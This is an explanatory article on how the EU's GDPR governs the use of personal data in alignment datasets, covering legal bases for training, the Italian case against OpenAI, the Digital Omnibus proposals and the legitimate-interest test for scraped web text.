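# Legal Bases for Training AI on Personal Data, and Their Effect on Alignment Datasets

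## Alignment datasets and the data protection law that reaches them

Alignment datasets are the collections of examples, ratings and flagged exchanges that developers use to teach a language model to be helpful and avoid harm. Much of this material comes from ordinary people's chatbot questions, forum posts and votes on which of two answers was better. Much of it is personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires developers who train on such data to have a legal ground, tell people about the use, and deal with those who object. The law therefore has some influence on what models learn, because data that developers cannot lawfully use, or that people withdraw, drop out of training.

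### What human data post-training uses

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and facts by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version of post-training as three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. The human data are these pairs of requests and answers, which are expensive to produce. For qualities like tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer. People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

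Hence the second step, which runs on comparisons. A rater sees one request with two answers and picks the better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed since its last update. The rater prefers the second. From many such choices (preference data) developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

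P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Developers fit the reward model by choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. This step needs no new ratings, but it does need realistic requests, and users' chats are an obvious source. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they still need much the same human data.

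Alongside the assistant, developers train safety classifiers, which sort requests and answers into harmful and acceptable. These classifiers learn from labelled examples of both kinds. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so conversations that automated systems or users have flagged for review are especially valuable as training examples.

The score depends on the request *x* as well as the answer *y*, because a preference between two answers means nothing without the request that prompted them. In a long chat, *x* is the whole conversation up to that point. This matters for the law because a developer who wants to learn from a rating has a technical reason to keep the conversation around it.

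### Where the data come from and whom they concern

Anthropic, which makes the chat assistant Claude, lists its sources in a public policy on model training: web pages that its crawler collects, datasets from third parties, material it generates internally, and users' chats where the user has opted in, sent feedback or triggered a flag. Anthropic says it does not seek information about particular individuals, but that some of the material will "incidentally" contain names, contact details and biographical facts. It may use the same material at several stages of training and for later models.

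**Web text.** Scraping, the automated collection of data from other people's websites, is best known as a source of pre-training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, notes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers also use scraped data to fine-tune existing models. Forums are well suited to fine-tuning because a question with a good reply is already close to a worked example. Many people on forums also describe their own lives, sometimes under their real names and sometimes under usernames that a search engine can connect to those names.

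**Chats.** Several research groups have studied how much personal data chatbot conversations contain, using histories that users donated. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of messages. Few messages stated demographics outright (1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender). People mostly revealed who they were through the circumstances they described, so a filter that looks for names and birth dates will miss most of the personal information.

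*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It rated 3.62% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because a stigmatised condition appeared next to a direct identifier. The users were volunteers from a crowdwork platform, and a language model labelled the conversations. The health categories include diet and sleep habits, so 21.31% is not the share of conversations about illness. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) counted an average of nine personal attributes in each real conversation about mental health.

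Users also write about other people, which *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found common when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted in an email exchange about complaints over living conditions and asked what to do next. The other people in such emails have no account with the chatbot's provider, so they have no settings to change.

**Ratings.** According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its consumer products presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This excludes files the user has connected from elsewhere, unless the user copied their content into the chat. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, but that does not remove names or addresses from the text itself.

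A user's rating of an answer is probably personal data in its own right. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who expresses them. The opinions in that case were written comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to an EU agency. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR, and a click expresses less of a person's thinking than a written comment does. Still, a click that a company can trace to an account records what the account holder thought of an answer.

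Anthropic may analyse flagged conversations to enforce its usage policy and may use them to train models for its Safeguards team, even where the user has not opted in to training. These conversations are likely to be the most sensitive items in any alignment dataset, because they can include users planning harm and users describing harm done to them.

Developers pay raters to write example answers and compare model outputs. The raters' choices and comments are data about the raters. Developers may also record raters' age, country or native language to check how varied the group is. A rater asked to invent a realistic request may use details about a real relative.

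Researchers have published large sets of real conversations that anyone can download. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension. WildChat contains about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users of a free-standing chatbot service, who knew in advance that their chats would be shared. Even so, *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that WildChat users disclosed identifiable information about themselves and others.

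Karnam and colleagues collected 138,000 conversations by asking 300 ChatGPT users to request their data from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access and donate it. Each user's export includes a list of the answers they had rated. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers now explicitly count chat transcripts, AI outputs and user feedback as personal data in their privacy policies.

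### The GDPR concepts that matter here

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to the "processing" of personal data, which covers practically anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, sorting and deleting. It binds organisations established in the EU, wherever their servers are. It also binds organisations elsewhere when they process the data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services, paid or free. An exemption for purely personal or household activity covers a man who asks a chatbot about his brother's divorce, but not the company that runs the chatbot.

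The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how the data are processed. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. If a lab hires a firm to scrape forums on its instructions, the EDPB's draft treats the lab as the controller and the firm as its processor. If the lab downloads a dataset that someone else has scraped, each is normally responsible for its own processing. By the same logic, a lab that trains on a public collection such as WildChat does not shift responsibility for that training to the collection's publishers.

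A person can be identifiable without being named. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and stores the key separately, but whoever holds the key still holds personal data. The Court of Justice added in its 2025 judgment that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data, and so may fall outside the rules, for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the people behind them. This is hard to rely on with chats, because the text often reveals who wrote it. Truly anonymous information is outside the GDPR. A finished model does not automatically count as anonymous, since attackers can sometimes extract training data from it. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

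Any processing of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the European Union's GDPR:

- **Consent:** the person has agreed to this specific use.
- **Contract:** the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps they asked for before signing one.
- **Legal obligation:** a law requires the controller to do it.
- **Vital interests:** it is necessary to protect someone's life or physical safety.
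- **Public task:** it is necessary for a task in the public interest or for official authority.
- **Legitimate interest:** it is necessary for an interest of the controller or of somebody else, and the rights and interests of the person concerned do not override that interest.

Most AI training on personal data relies on the legal basis of legitimate interests, which is subject to a three-step test. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using data on health, sexuality, religion and similar matters unless one of its own exceptions applies in addition to a legal basis.

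Two principles in Article 5 then limit what a controller may do even with a valid basis. Purpose limitation means that the controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not go on to use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A person who describes a rash to a chatbot wants an answer about the rash. Whether the company may later train on that message depends partly on what it told the user at the start. If training was not among the stated purposes, and neither consent nor a specific law covers it, Article 6(4) sets out what the company has to consider:

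- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context and the relationship with the user;
- how sensitive the data are;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. The EDPB's draft allows training on large volumes of data, but not on personal data that the training could do without. This creates a conflict for ratings, because a reward model needs the context of a rating, but seldom all of it, and hardly ever the user's surname. Article 5 also makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a lab that cannot show why it kept whole conversations has a compliance problem even if its reasons were good.

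### Who interprets the rules

The GDPR is binding, and so are the Court of Justice's interpretations of it. National data protection authorities investigate companies, issue orders and impose fines, and their decisions bind the company concerned unless a court overturns them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many large technology firms because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Anthropic's controller for European users, for example, is an Irish subsidiary.

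Most of what the EDPB publishes is guidance. It wrote Opinion 28/2024 because the DPC asked for one, noting that national authorities had no common position on AI models. The opinion is addressed to those authorities, who "should take utmost account of" it when they investigate. A lab may depart from it and argue its case in court, though few would choose to. The scraping guidelines have less weight for now because the EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. They also don't cover data that an organisation already holds, so they are of little direct help to a lab with its users' chats.

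The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, including a narrower definition of personal data. The member states rejected that definition in their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They do want the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest for AI. The European Parliament will probably not take a position before February 2027, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The present rules apply until the institutions agree.

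### An example: 200,000 items about health worries

A hypothetical lab with users across the EU finds that its assistant alarms people with trivial symptoms and sometimes reassures people who ought to see a doctor. To fix this, the lab plans a post-training dataset of 200,000 items from five sources.

| Source | Items | What one item holds | Main use | People it may concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
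| Public forum exchanges | 80,000 | A question about symptoms and the replies to it | Worked examples | Posters, repliers, relatives and doctors they mention |
| Users' chats | 60,000 | A conversation with the assistant | Realistic requests, worked examples | Users and anyone they write about |
| Rated replies | 40,000 | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down with the conversation around it | Reward model | Users, as patients and as raters, and anyone they write about |
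| Flagged conversations | 5,000 | An exchange marked for safety review, such as talk of self-harm or overdose | Safety classifier | Users in crisis, people they fear or might hurt |
| Paid raters' work | 15,000 | A written answer, or a choice between two answers | Worked examples, reward model | Raters, and real people behind the cases they invent |

The number of people in a dataset is hard to estimate from the number of items. The 300 donors in Karnam and colleagues' study averaged about 460 conversations each, whereas nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one. The lab's 60,000 chats could come from a few hundred heavy users or from tens of thousands of occasional ones. Because the lab is selecting for health content, the proportion of items with health data will be far above the 21% that Zaman and Hoque found in general use.

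A user might tell a chatbot that her mother, who is 71 and diabetic, has been dizzy since changing tablets, and paste in a letter from the clinic signed by the doctor. Even if the lab removes the daughter's account ID, it still holds the mother's diagnosis and the names of both mother and doctor. If the daughter gives the reply a thumbs-up, the letter also enters the dataset of rated replies. The EDPB's opinion defines first-party data as data the controller collected from the person they concern, which is narrower than the usual meaning of data a company holds from its own users. Under the EDPB's definition, only what the daughter wrote about herself is first-party data, because the lab obtained the information about her mother and the doctor from her rather than from them.

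## Choosing a legal basis before collection

A lab has to choose its legal basis before it collects any personal data. The GDPR requires the lab to tell people which basis it relies on, and if it collects the data directly from them, it must tell them at the time of collection. The basis also affects which rights people have. They can withdraw consent, and they can object to processing based on legitimate interest, but they have neither right when the processing is necessary for a contract with them.

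Labs choose a legal basis for each data source, and sometimes for each person, because one conversation can contain data about both people who agreed to its use and people who have never heard of the lab.

### Which bases a private lab can use

Three of the six bases in Article 6 are practically useless for training at a private company. Legal obligation applies only when EU or national law requires the processing. A law requiring developers to reduce their models' risks is not enough, because developers can decide how to do so. Public task applies only when a law assigns the task to the lab. Vital interests might justify giving a suicidal user's location to an ambulance service, but not adding the conversation to a training set months later.

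The other three are realistic:

| Basis | What the lab must be able to show | What the person can do | Where it fits in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person made a free, specific and informed choice by a clear action | Withdraw at any time | Volunteers, opt-in programmes, optional questions to raters |
| Contract | The lab cannot perform its contract with this person without the processing | End the contract | Work by raters whom the lab hires itself |
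| Legitimate interest | The processing passes the three-step test | Object | Scraped text, flagged conversations, people whom users mention |

### Consent

Consent works best when the lab is in direct contact with people and they lose nothing by refusing. Volunteers who donate their chat histories to researchers are the clearest case. An opt-in programme can also work if the request names training as the purpose and the chatbot works just as well for users who decline. A training setting that is on by default does not produce consent, because the user has done nothing to agree. A lab that uses such a setting normally relies on legitimate interest and lets users opt out.

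Consent is harder to rely on with paid raters. The lab can explain everything to them, but someone who depends on the work may not feel free to refuse, and consent does not count as freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power. Consent is most convincing for requests a rater can decline without losing pay, such as questions about age or native language, or a task that involves describing their own health.

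Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Once a person withdraws, the lab must stop using their data, and must delete it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Training done before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the lab must leave the data out of later training runs, which matters because labs reuse the same material for later models. Whether the lab must also do something about a model it has already trained depends on whether that model still contains the person's data. According to the EDPB, a lab cannot switch to legitimate interest when people withdraw, so a lab that chooses consent has to be willing to lose the data.

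A lab also has to be able to find the items it must remove. If it cuts the link between a conversation and the account it came from, it protects the user's privacy but can no longer identify those items. Pseudonymisation avoids this problem but leaves the dataset clearly within the GDPR.

The EDPB considers consent mostly inapplicable to scraping. A scraper usually cannot contact the people whose posts it collects, so it cannot inform them or record their agreement. Publishing a post isn't consent to training either. Someone who asked a forum about a rash in 2014 chose who could read the question, and few people then could have imagined a chatbot learning from it.

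### Contract and research

Providing a chatbot under a contract involves processing the user's messages. Training on them is different, because the existing model can answer a question whether or not a future model learns from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to something integral to that contract. Mentioning training in the terms of service does not make it indispensable.

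OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that ChatGPT users had been able to keep their conversations out of training since the launch in November 2022, at first by contacting support and from February 2023 through an online form. If the service runs normally for people who have opted out, it does not need to train on their data. In April 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop treating contract as its basis for training (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). OpenAI maintained that it relied on contract only to provide the service.

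Labs also describe their work as research, but research is a purpose for using the data, and a lab still needs one of the six legal bases. A public university can often rely on public task for its research, while a private lab will need consent or legitimate interest.

Under the GDPR, a controller with suitable safeguards may reuse data for scientific research even if it collected them for something else, and may keep them for longer. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research as scientific research, so a lab might claim these advantages for a published study of how models answer health questions. The claim is weaker when the dataset's main purpose is to improve a product.

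The word "research" is also too vague to put in a privacy notice without explanation. OpenAI's notice of March 2023 listed "to conduct research" among its purposes. OpenAI argued that this covered fine-tuning on users' conversations, and that its research included safety, alignment and learning from human feedback. Users were unlikely to infer from the phrase that the research included a reward model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) criticised the phrase as generic because it didn't tell users precisely what the research was or how far it went.

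### Bases for the 200,000 items

The hypothetical lab that wants to improve its assistant's health advice could assign its bases as follows.

| Source | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public forum exchanges (80,000) | Legitimate interest | The lab has no practical way to ask the posters |
| Users' chats (60,000) | Consent | The lab can ask its own users, and it is deliberately selecting health content |
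| Rated replies (40,000) | Consent, which the lab requests before a user's first rating | The rating is of little use without the conversation, which contains the same kind of health content |
| Flagged conversations (5,000) | Legitimate interest | Users planning harm would tend to refuse, and a user in crisis is in no position to consider the request |
| Paid raters' work (15,000) | Contract if the lab hires the raters, legitimate interest if a vendor does | The answers and choices are what the lab is paying for, but a vendor's workers have no contract with the lab |

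Consent is the basis chosen for chats and ratings because they include health data. Health data need an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis, and explicit consent is the easiest exception for a company to use with its own users. Once the lab has asked for explicit consent, it may as well rely on consent as its legal basis under Article 6 too. For chats in general, legitimate interest is a serious alternative, and OpenAI claimed it as its basis. The forum posts and flagged conversations still need an Article 9 exception, which is harder to find than a legal basis.

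A user's consent doesn't cover the other people mentioned in a chat. A daughter who pastes in a letter from her mother's clinic can consent to the use of what she wrote about herself, but not on behalf of her mother or the doctor. For their data, the lab would have to rely on legitimate interest, and no Article 9 exception obviously covers the mother's diagnosis. The safest course is to leave the letter out, or to remove enough detail that nobody could identify the mother or the doctor.

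Raters can also introduce personal data when they base an invented case on a real relative. OpenAI told the Garante that it instructed outside collaborators to keep personal data out of its fine-tuning datasets. Such an instruction is easy to give, but it depends on people following it.

### The Italian decision against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban in April in return for a list of changes, including the new basis for training, but continued its investigation. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million, 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

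The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training before the processing began. OpenAI said it relied on legitimate interest and submitted two documents in support. One was an impact assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The other was an undated assessment of its legitimate interest, which OpenAI submitted in November 2023 after the Garante asked for more information.

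OpenAI argued in its defence that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. It also argued that the GDPR did not apply to its work until people in the EU started using ChatGPT. It began documenting its legitimate interest on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. The Garante held that this was too late because the GDPR had applied from launch day.

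The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis for training ChatGPT. It regarded that as an ongoing matter for Ireland's DPC and sent the file there. Its own finding concerned accountability, the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance. A company with a suitable basis could break the same rule by failing to record it in time. Chiara notes that users were also less able to exercise their right to object, because the privacy notice did not clearly state the basis and the interests behind it.

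The €15 million fine was only partly for the missing legal basis. It also covered poor information for users and non-users, the absence of age checks, a failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach, and an inadequate response to an earlier order to inform the public.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main EU establishment in one country answers to that country's authority for cross-border processing. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued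 that the rule did not cover violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have transferred its case, as other national authorities had.

Because this point decided the case, the court did not examine the other nine grounds, one of which concerned the legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the enforcement decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe and considers its findings difficult to contest on the merits. That is a commentator's opinion. As of late 2026, the annulment is the latest reported ruling, and no court has decided whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* notes that the question now falls to the DPC, at least in principle, with no timetable.

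The decision therefore sets no precedent. But the duty it applied comes from the GDPR itself, and any authority can ask a lab for the same documents. A dated assessment written before the first item entered the dataset would have answered the Garante's main complaint about OpenAI's legal basis.

### The attempt to write the answer into law

The European Commission tried to settle the matter with its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, which it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Two of its proposals directly concern AI training. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow a limited amount of special category data to remain in AI datasets and models.

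According to White, a February 2026 joint opinion by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the package's new definition of personal data because of its possible effect on pseudonymised data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data." Article 88c departed less from the EDPB's views, since the EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can support AI training if the developer passes the three-step test.

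The member states, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position on Article 88c within a few months. Their compromise text of 15 April explicitly opposed it, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But a text of 21 May contained new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that what remained of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals, which explain a law but are not binding in themselves.

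By October the rule was back in the binding text as Article 88bis, which the Council adopted on 21 October as part of its negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany had been pressing for more deregulation, including a plan to exempt certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was hardly a defence of stricter privacy rules.

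The European Parliament has not yet taken a position, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that they are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Parliament plans to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and Commission can start only after that.

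### Arguments for and against the proposal

The main argument for the proposal is that it would give developers legal certainty. Many already rely on legitimate interest, but lawyers dispute whether they may, and a developer can spend a great deal on a model before finding out. An explicit rule would bind every national authority and court in the EU, unlike an EDPB opinion. PPC Land cites an analysis of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions that found deep disagreement among authorities about the bases for training generative models. The Irish government, which led the Council's negotiations, expects the wider package to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation.

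Labs would probably get less certainty than this suggests. As KIberblick explains, Article 88bis refers to legitimate interest under the existing Article 6, so the balancing test remains. A court could no longer hold that AI training cannot be a legitimate interest, but it could still hold that a particular lab did not need 80,000 forum exchanges, or that the posters' rights outweighed the lab's interest in them.

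noyb, the privacy group that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, reads the text very differently. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI", including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It expects the largest US companies to gain most, because they hold the most data and have the capital to use them. If KIberblick's account of the wording is right, "automatically" goes too far. But noyb has a point about the practical effect, since an authority may be reluctant to find that people's rights prevail over a use that the legislature has just singled out for approval.

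The two sources also disagree about the safeguards. According to KIberblick, the Council's text applies the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. noyb replies that the rights and duties the Council mentions would apply anyway. noyb is right about processing based on legitimate interest, which Article 21 already covers, but the Council's text would add a right to object to processing based on contract or consent. It is still weaker on objections than the Commission's original draft, which offered an unconditional right, because Article 21 lets a controller refuse on compelling grounds.

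Some governments objected in principle to a special rule. Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, since lawmakers would otherwise have to amend it for each new technology. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data.

The proposed exception for sensitive data would do little to help the lab with the health dataset, because the Council's version covers such data only where they are incidental and residual. The developer must not collect them on purpose and must delete any it finds. Where deletion is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception suits a developer that picked up some medical details by accident while scraping millions of pages, but a lab that searches its users' chats for symptoms is collecting health data on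 purpose.

Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, makes a broader case against the reforms in a 78-page paper of October 2026. The law firm that commissioned it lists his four conclusions in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). Three concern the existing law. Korff holds that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions by AI, and that the exemptions in the EU's AI Act, including those for research and pre-release testing, are unjustified. He also argues that the AI Act's exceptions to purpose limitation and to the rules on sensitive data weaken these protections where people need them most.

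In his remaining conclusion, on the Omnibus, Korff welcomes the withdrawal of the new definition of personal data. But he warns that efforts to revive it continue, and that adopting it would undermine data protection in breach of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. None of his four conclusions is specifically about Article 88c. The definition matters more for his argument, because a lab needs a legal basis only if it holds personal data.

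The Council has kept the old definition but would add an Article 25a on pseudonymisation. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data would then not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. This largely follows a 2025 Court of Justice decision. A lab that bought coded preference data from a vendor might then need no legal basis for its own copy, although the vendor would still need one. That could work for a bare list of votes but is much less likely to work when each vote comes with a conversation.

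## The legitimate-interest test for text scraped from the web

In practice, legitimate interest is the only legal basis a private lab can use for text scraped from the web. Before it starts scraping, the lab must pass a three-step test and write down its reasoning. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the lab's interest.

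The EDPB has explained the test in three documents. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) applies it to AI models. *Guidelines 1/2024* (EDPB, 2026) explains legitimate interest for all kinds of processing and became final on 10 November 2026, two years after the first draft. The guidelines on web scraping are the most specific of the three, but they are still a draft. The consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the July version. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, Hengesbaugh of Baker McKenzie expects no major changes in the final text and warns companies that an authority investigating them will ask for their written assessment early on.

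Most companies that fail the test fail at the third step, balancing, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, which describes an EDPB review of past cases. The first two steps still matter because what a lab writes there determines what is weighed in the third.

### Step one: whether a safer model is a legitimate interest

An interest is the benefit a controller hopes to gain, and a purpose is what it does with the data to obtain that benefit. For the hypothetical lab with the health dataset, the interest is an assistant that gives sound advice about symptoms, and the purpose is to fine-tune the assistant on real questions and answers. According to the EDPB, an interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and "real and present, not speculative".

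The opinion gives three examples from AI: developing a chatbot that assists users, detecting fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving threat detection in an information system. Safety training is not among them, but it seems very likely to qualify, because if building a chatbot is a legitimate interest, so is making it less likely to hurt its users. The interest can also belong to someone other than the lab. BCLP's *Web scraping for AI training in France* (2025) mentions the interests of the AI system's users and the wider public.

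A lab can go wrong by wording its interest too vaguely. "AI safety" and "alignment" could cover almost any training. A better statement would be that tests show the lab's assistant missing signs of a stroke, and that the lab wants to correct this in the next release. That identifies the fault, the people it endangers and when the work will be finished. Collecting posts in case a future model develops some unknown fault would be speculative. Research on long-term risks falls in between, and a lab would do best to tie it to a behaviour it can already observe or test for.

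Developers of general-purpose models often cannot say exactly how people will use them. When they cannot, the EDPB recommends in its scraping draft that they at least state whether the objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

Stating the interest precisely limits how the lab can reuse the data. If the lab justifies its forum data by the need for better medical advice, it cannot reuse the same posts a year later to make the assistant funnier without a new assessment. It might also have to give the people who wrote the posts a new explanation.

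Safety may also count for more than profit in the third step. The Belgian lawyer Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more than the first draft did, but still allow some legitimate interests to weigh more than others. Labs will want to describe their projects as safety work, but authorities have reason to be sceptical, since an assistant that gives better health advice also attracts more paying customers. An honest assessment would state both interests and provide evidence for the safety benefit.

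A legitimate interest does not justify processing personal data if people's rights outweigh it. In the 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing, its impact on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

### Step two: whether the lab needs the data

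The necessity step requires that the data actually help to achieve the purpose and that there be no less intrusive way to achieve it. Under the EDPB's final guidelines, the question is whether other means could reasonably achieve the result "just as effectively".

The words "just as effectively" matter for alignment work, where substitutes for real text are often decent but not as good. In a footnote to its opinion, the EDPB also quotes a stricter standard from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. In his view, the alternative need only be adequate, not the most effective. A lab that can show that real posts produce a better model may use them under the EDPB's wording, but under Maduro's it would have to use invented questions once those were good enough. Authorities are likely to apply the EDPB's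 wording, which is more recent, but a lab that can show only a slight improvement is taking a risk.

The EDPB distinguishes untargeted scraping, where a crawler follows every link it finds, from targeted scraping, which uses criteria such as language or topic. Its draft suggests that narrowing the criteria may be crucial for passing the necessity step. Before collecting anything, a lab should define those criteria, map the data it expects to find, filter out categories it does not need, such as bank details or locations, and exclude sites used mainly by minors. During and after collection, it should remove data in a recognisable format, such as phone numbers.

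For the 80,000 forum exchanges, the lab might sensibly collect only threads in the symptoms section from the last five years that have at least one substantive reply. It does not need profile pages, photographs, signatures or lists of each member's other posts. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the legal use of social media data in AI research, likewise says that researchers cannot scrape a whole section of Reddit just in case some posts turn out to be useful.

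**Less intrusive alternatives.** Under the opinion, using personal data is unnecessary if a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The draft says developers should consider synthetic data (artificially generated text) before they scrape. A lab can test whether synthetic data is enough by fine-tuning one copy of its model on a few thousand synthetic exchanges and another on the same number of real ones, then comparing how often each misses an emergency. If the results are the same, the lab has no case for scraping. If the copy trained on real posts does better, the lab has stronger evidence than most companies could offer that it needs real data.

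The hypothetical lab also plans to use 60,000 chats from users who consent, so an authority may well ask why it needs strangers' forum posts too. The lab could answer that forum threads contain things chats lack, such as a nurse correcting another member's bad advice, or someone returning after a month to report the diagnosis. It would have to check that its sample contains such threads.

Even if training requires real exchanges, it usually doesn't require real names. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, and considers this especially suitable for language models because the person's identity seldom matters to what the model learns. For example, a model learns the same thing from a reply about chest pain whether the patient is called Marta or Ingrid.

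### Does targeted scraping make people easier to identify?

A developer might pre-train on a broad sweep of the web, but it fine-tunes for alignment on a narrower set of text about a particular subject or in a particular style. The narrower set should be easier to defend under the principle of data minimisation. However, the people in it might also be easier to identify, because they all belong to a small and known group.

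Example 3 in the draft is very close to this case. A provider wants to fine-tune a language model and collects text from a closed group of 5,000 people who have spent the last two years discussing one topic in their own professional or social jargon. The data includes their full names, email addresses and participant IDs. The EDPB concludes that the provider must tell each person individually about the scraping. Under the GDPR, it must do so within a month of obtaining the data at the latest.

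Scrapers normally hope to rely on a GDPR exemption from informing people individually, which applies when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the controller publishes the information instead. In Example 2 of the draft, a developer collects a very large volume of posts from social media and forums, some of them 20 years old, without direct identifiers. It has no way of contacting the people who wrote them, so a clear notice on its website is enough, together with other protective measures such as leaving out pages where people are directly identifiable.

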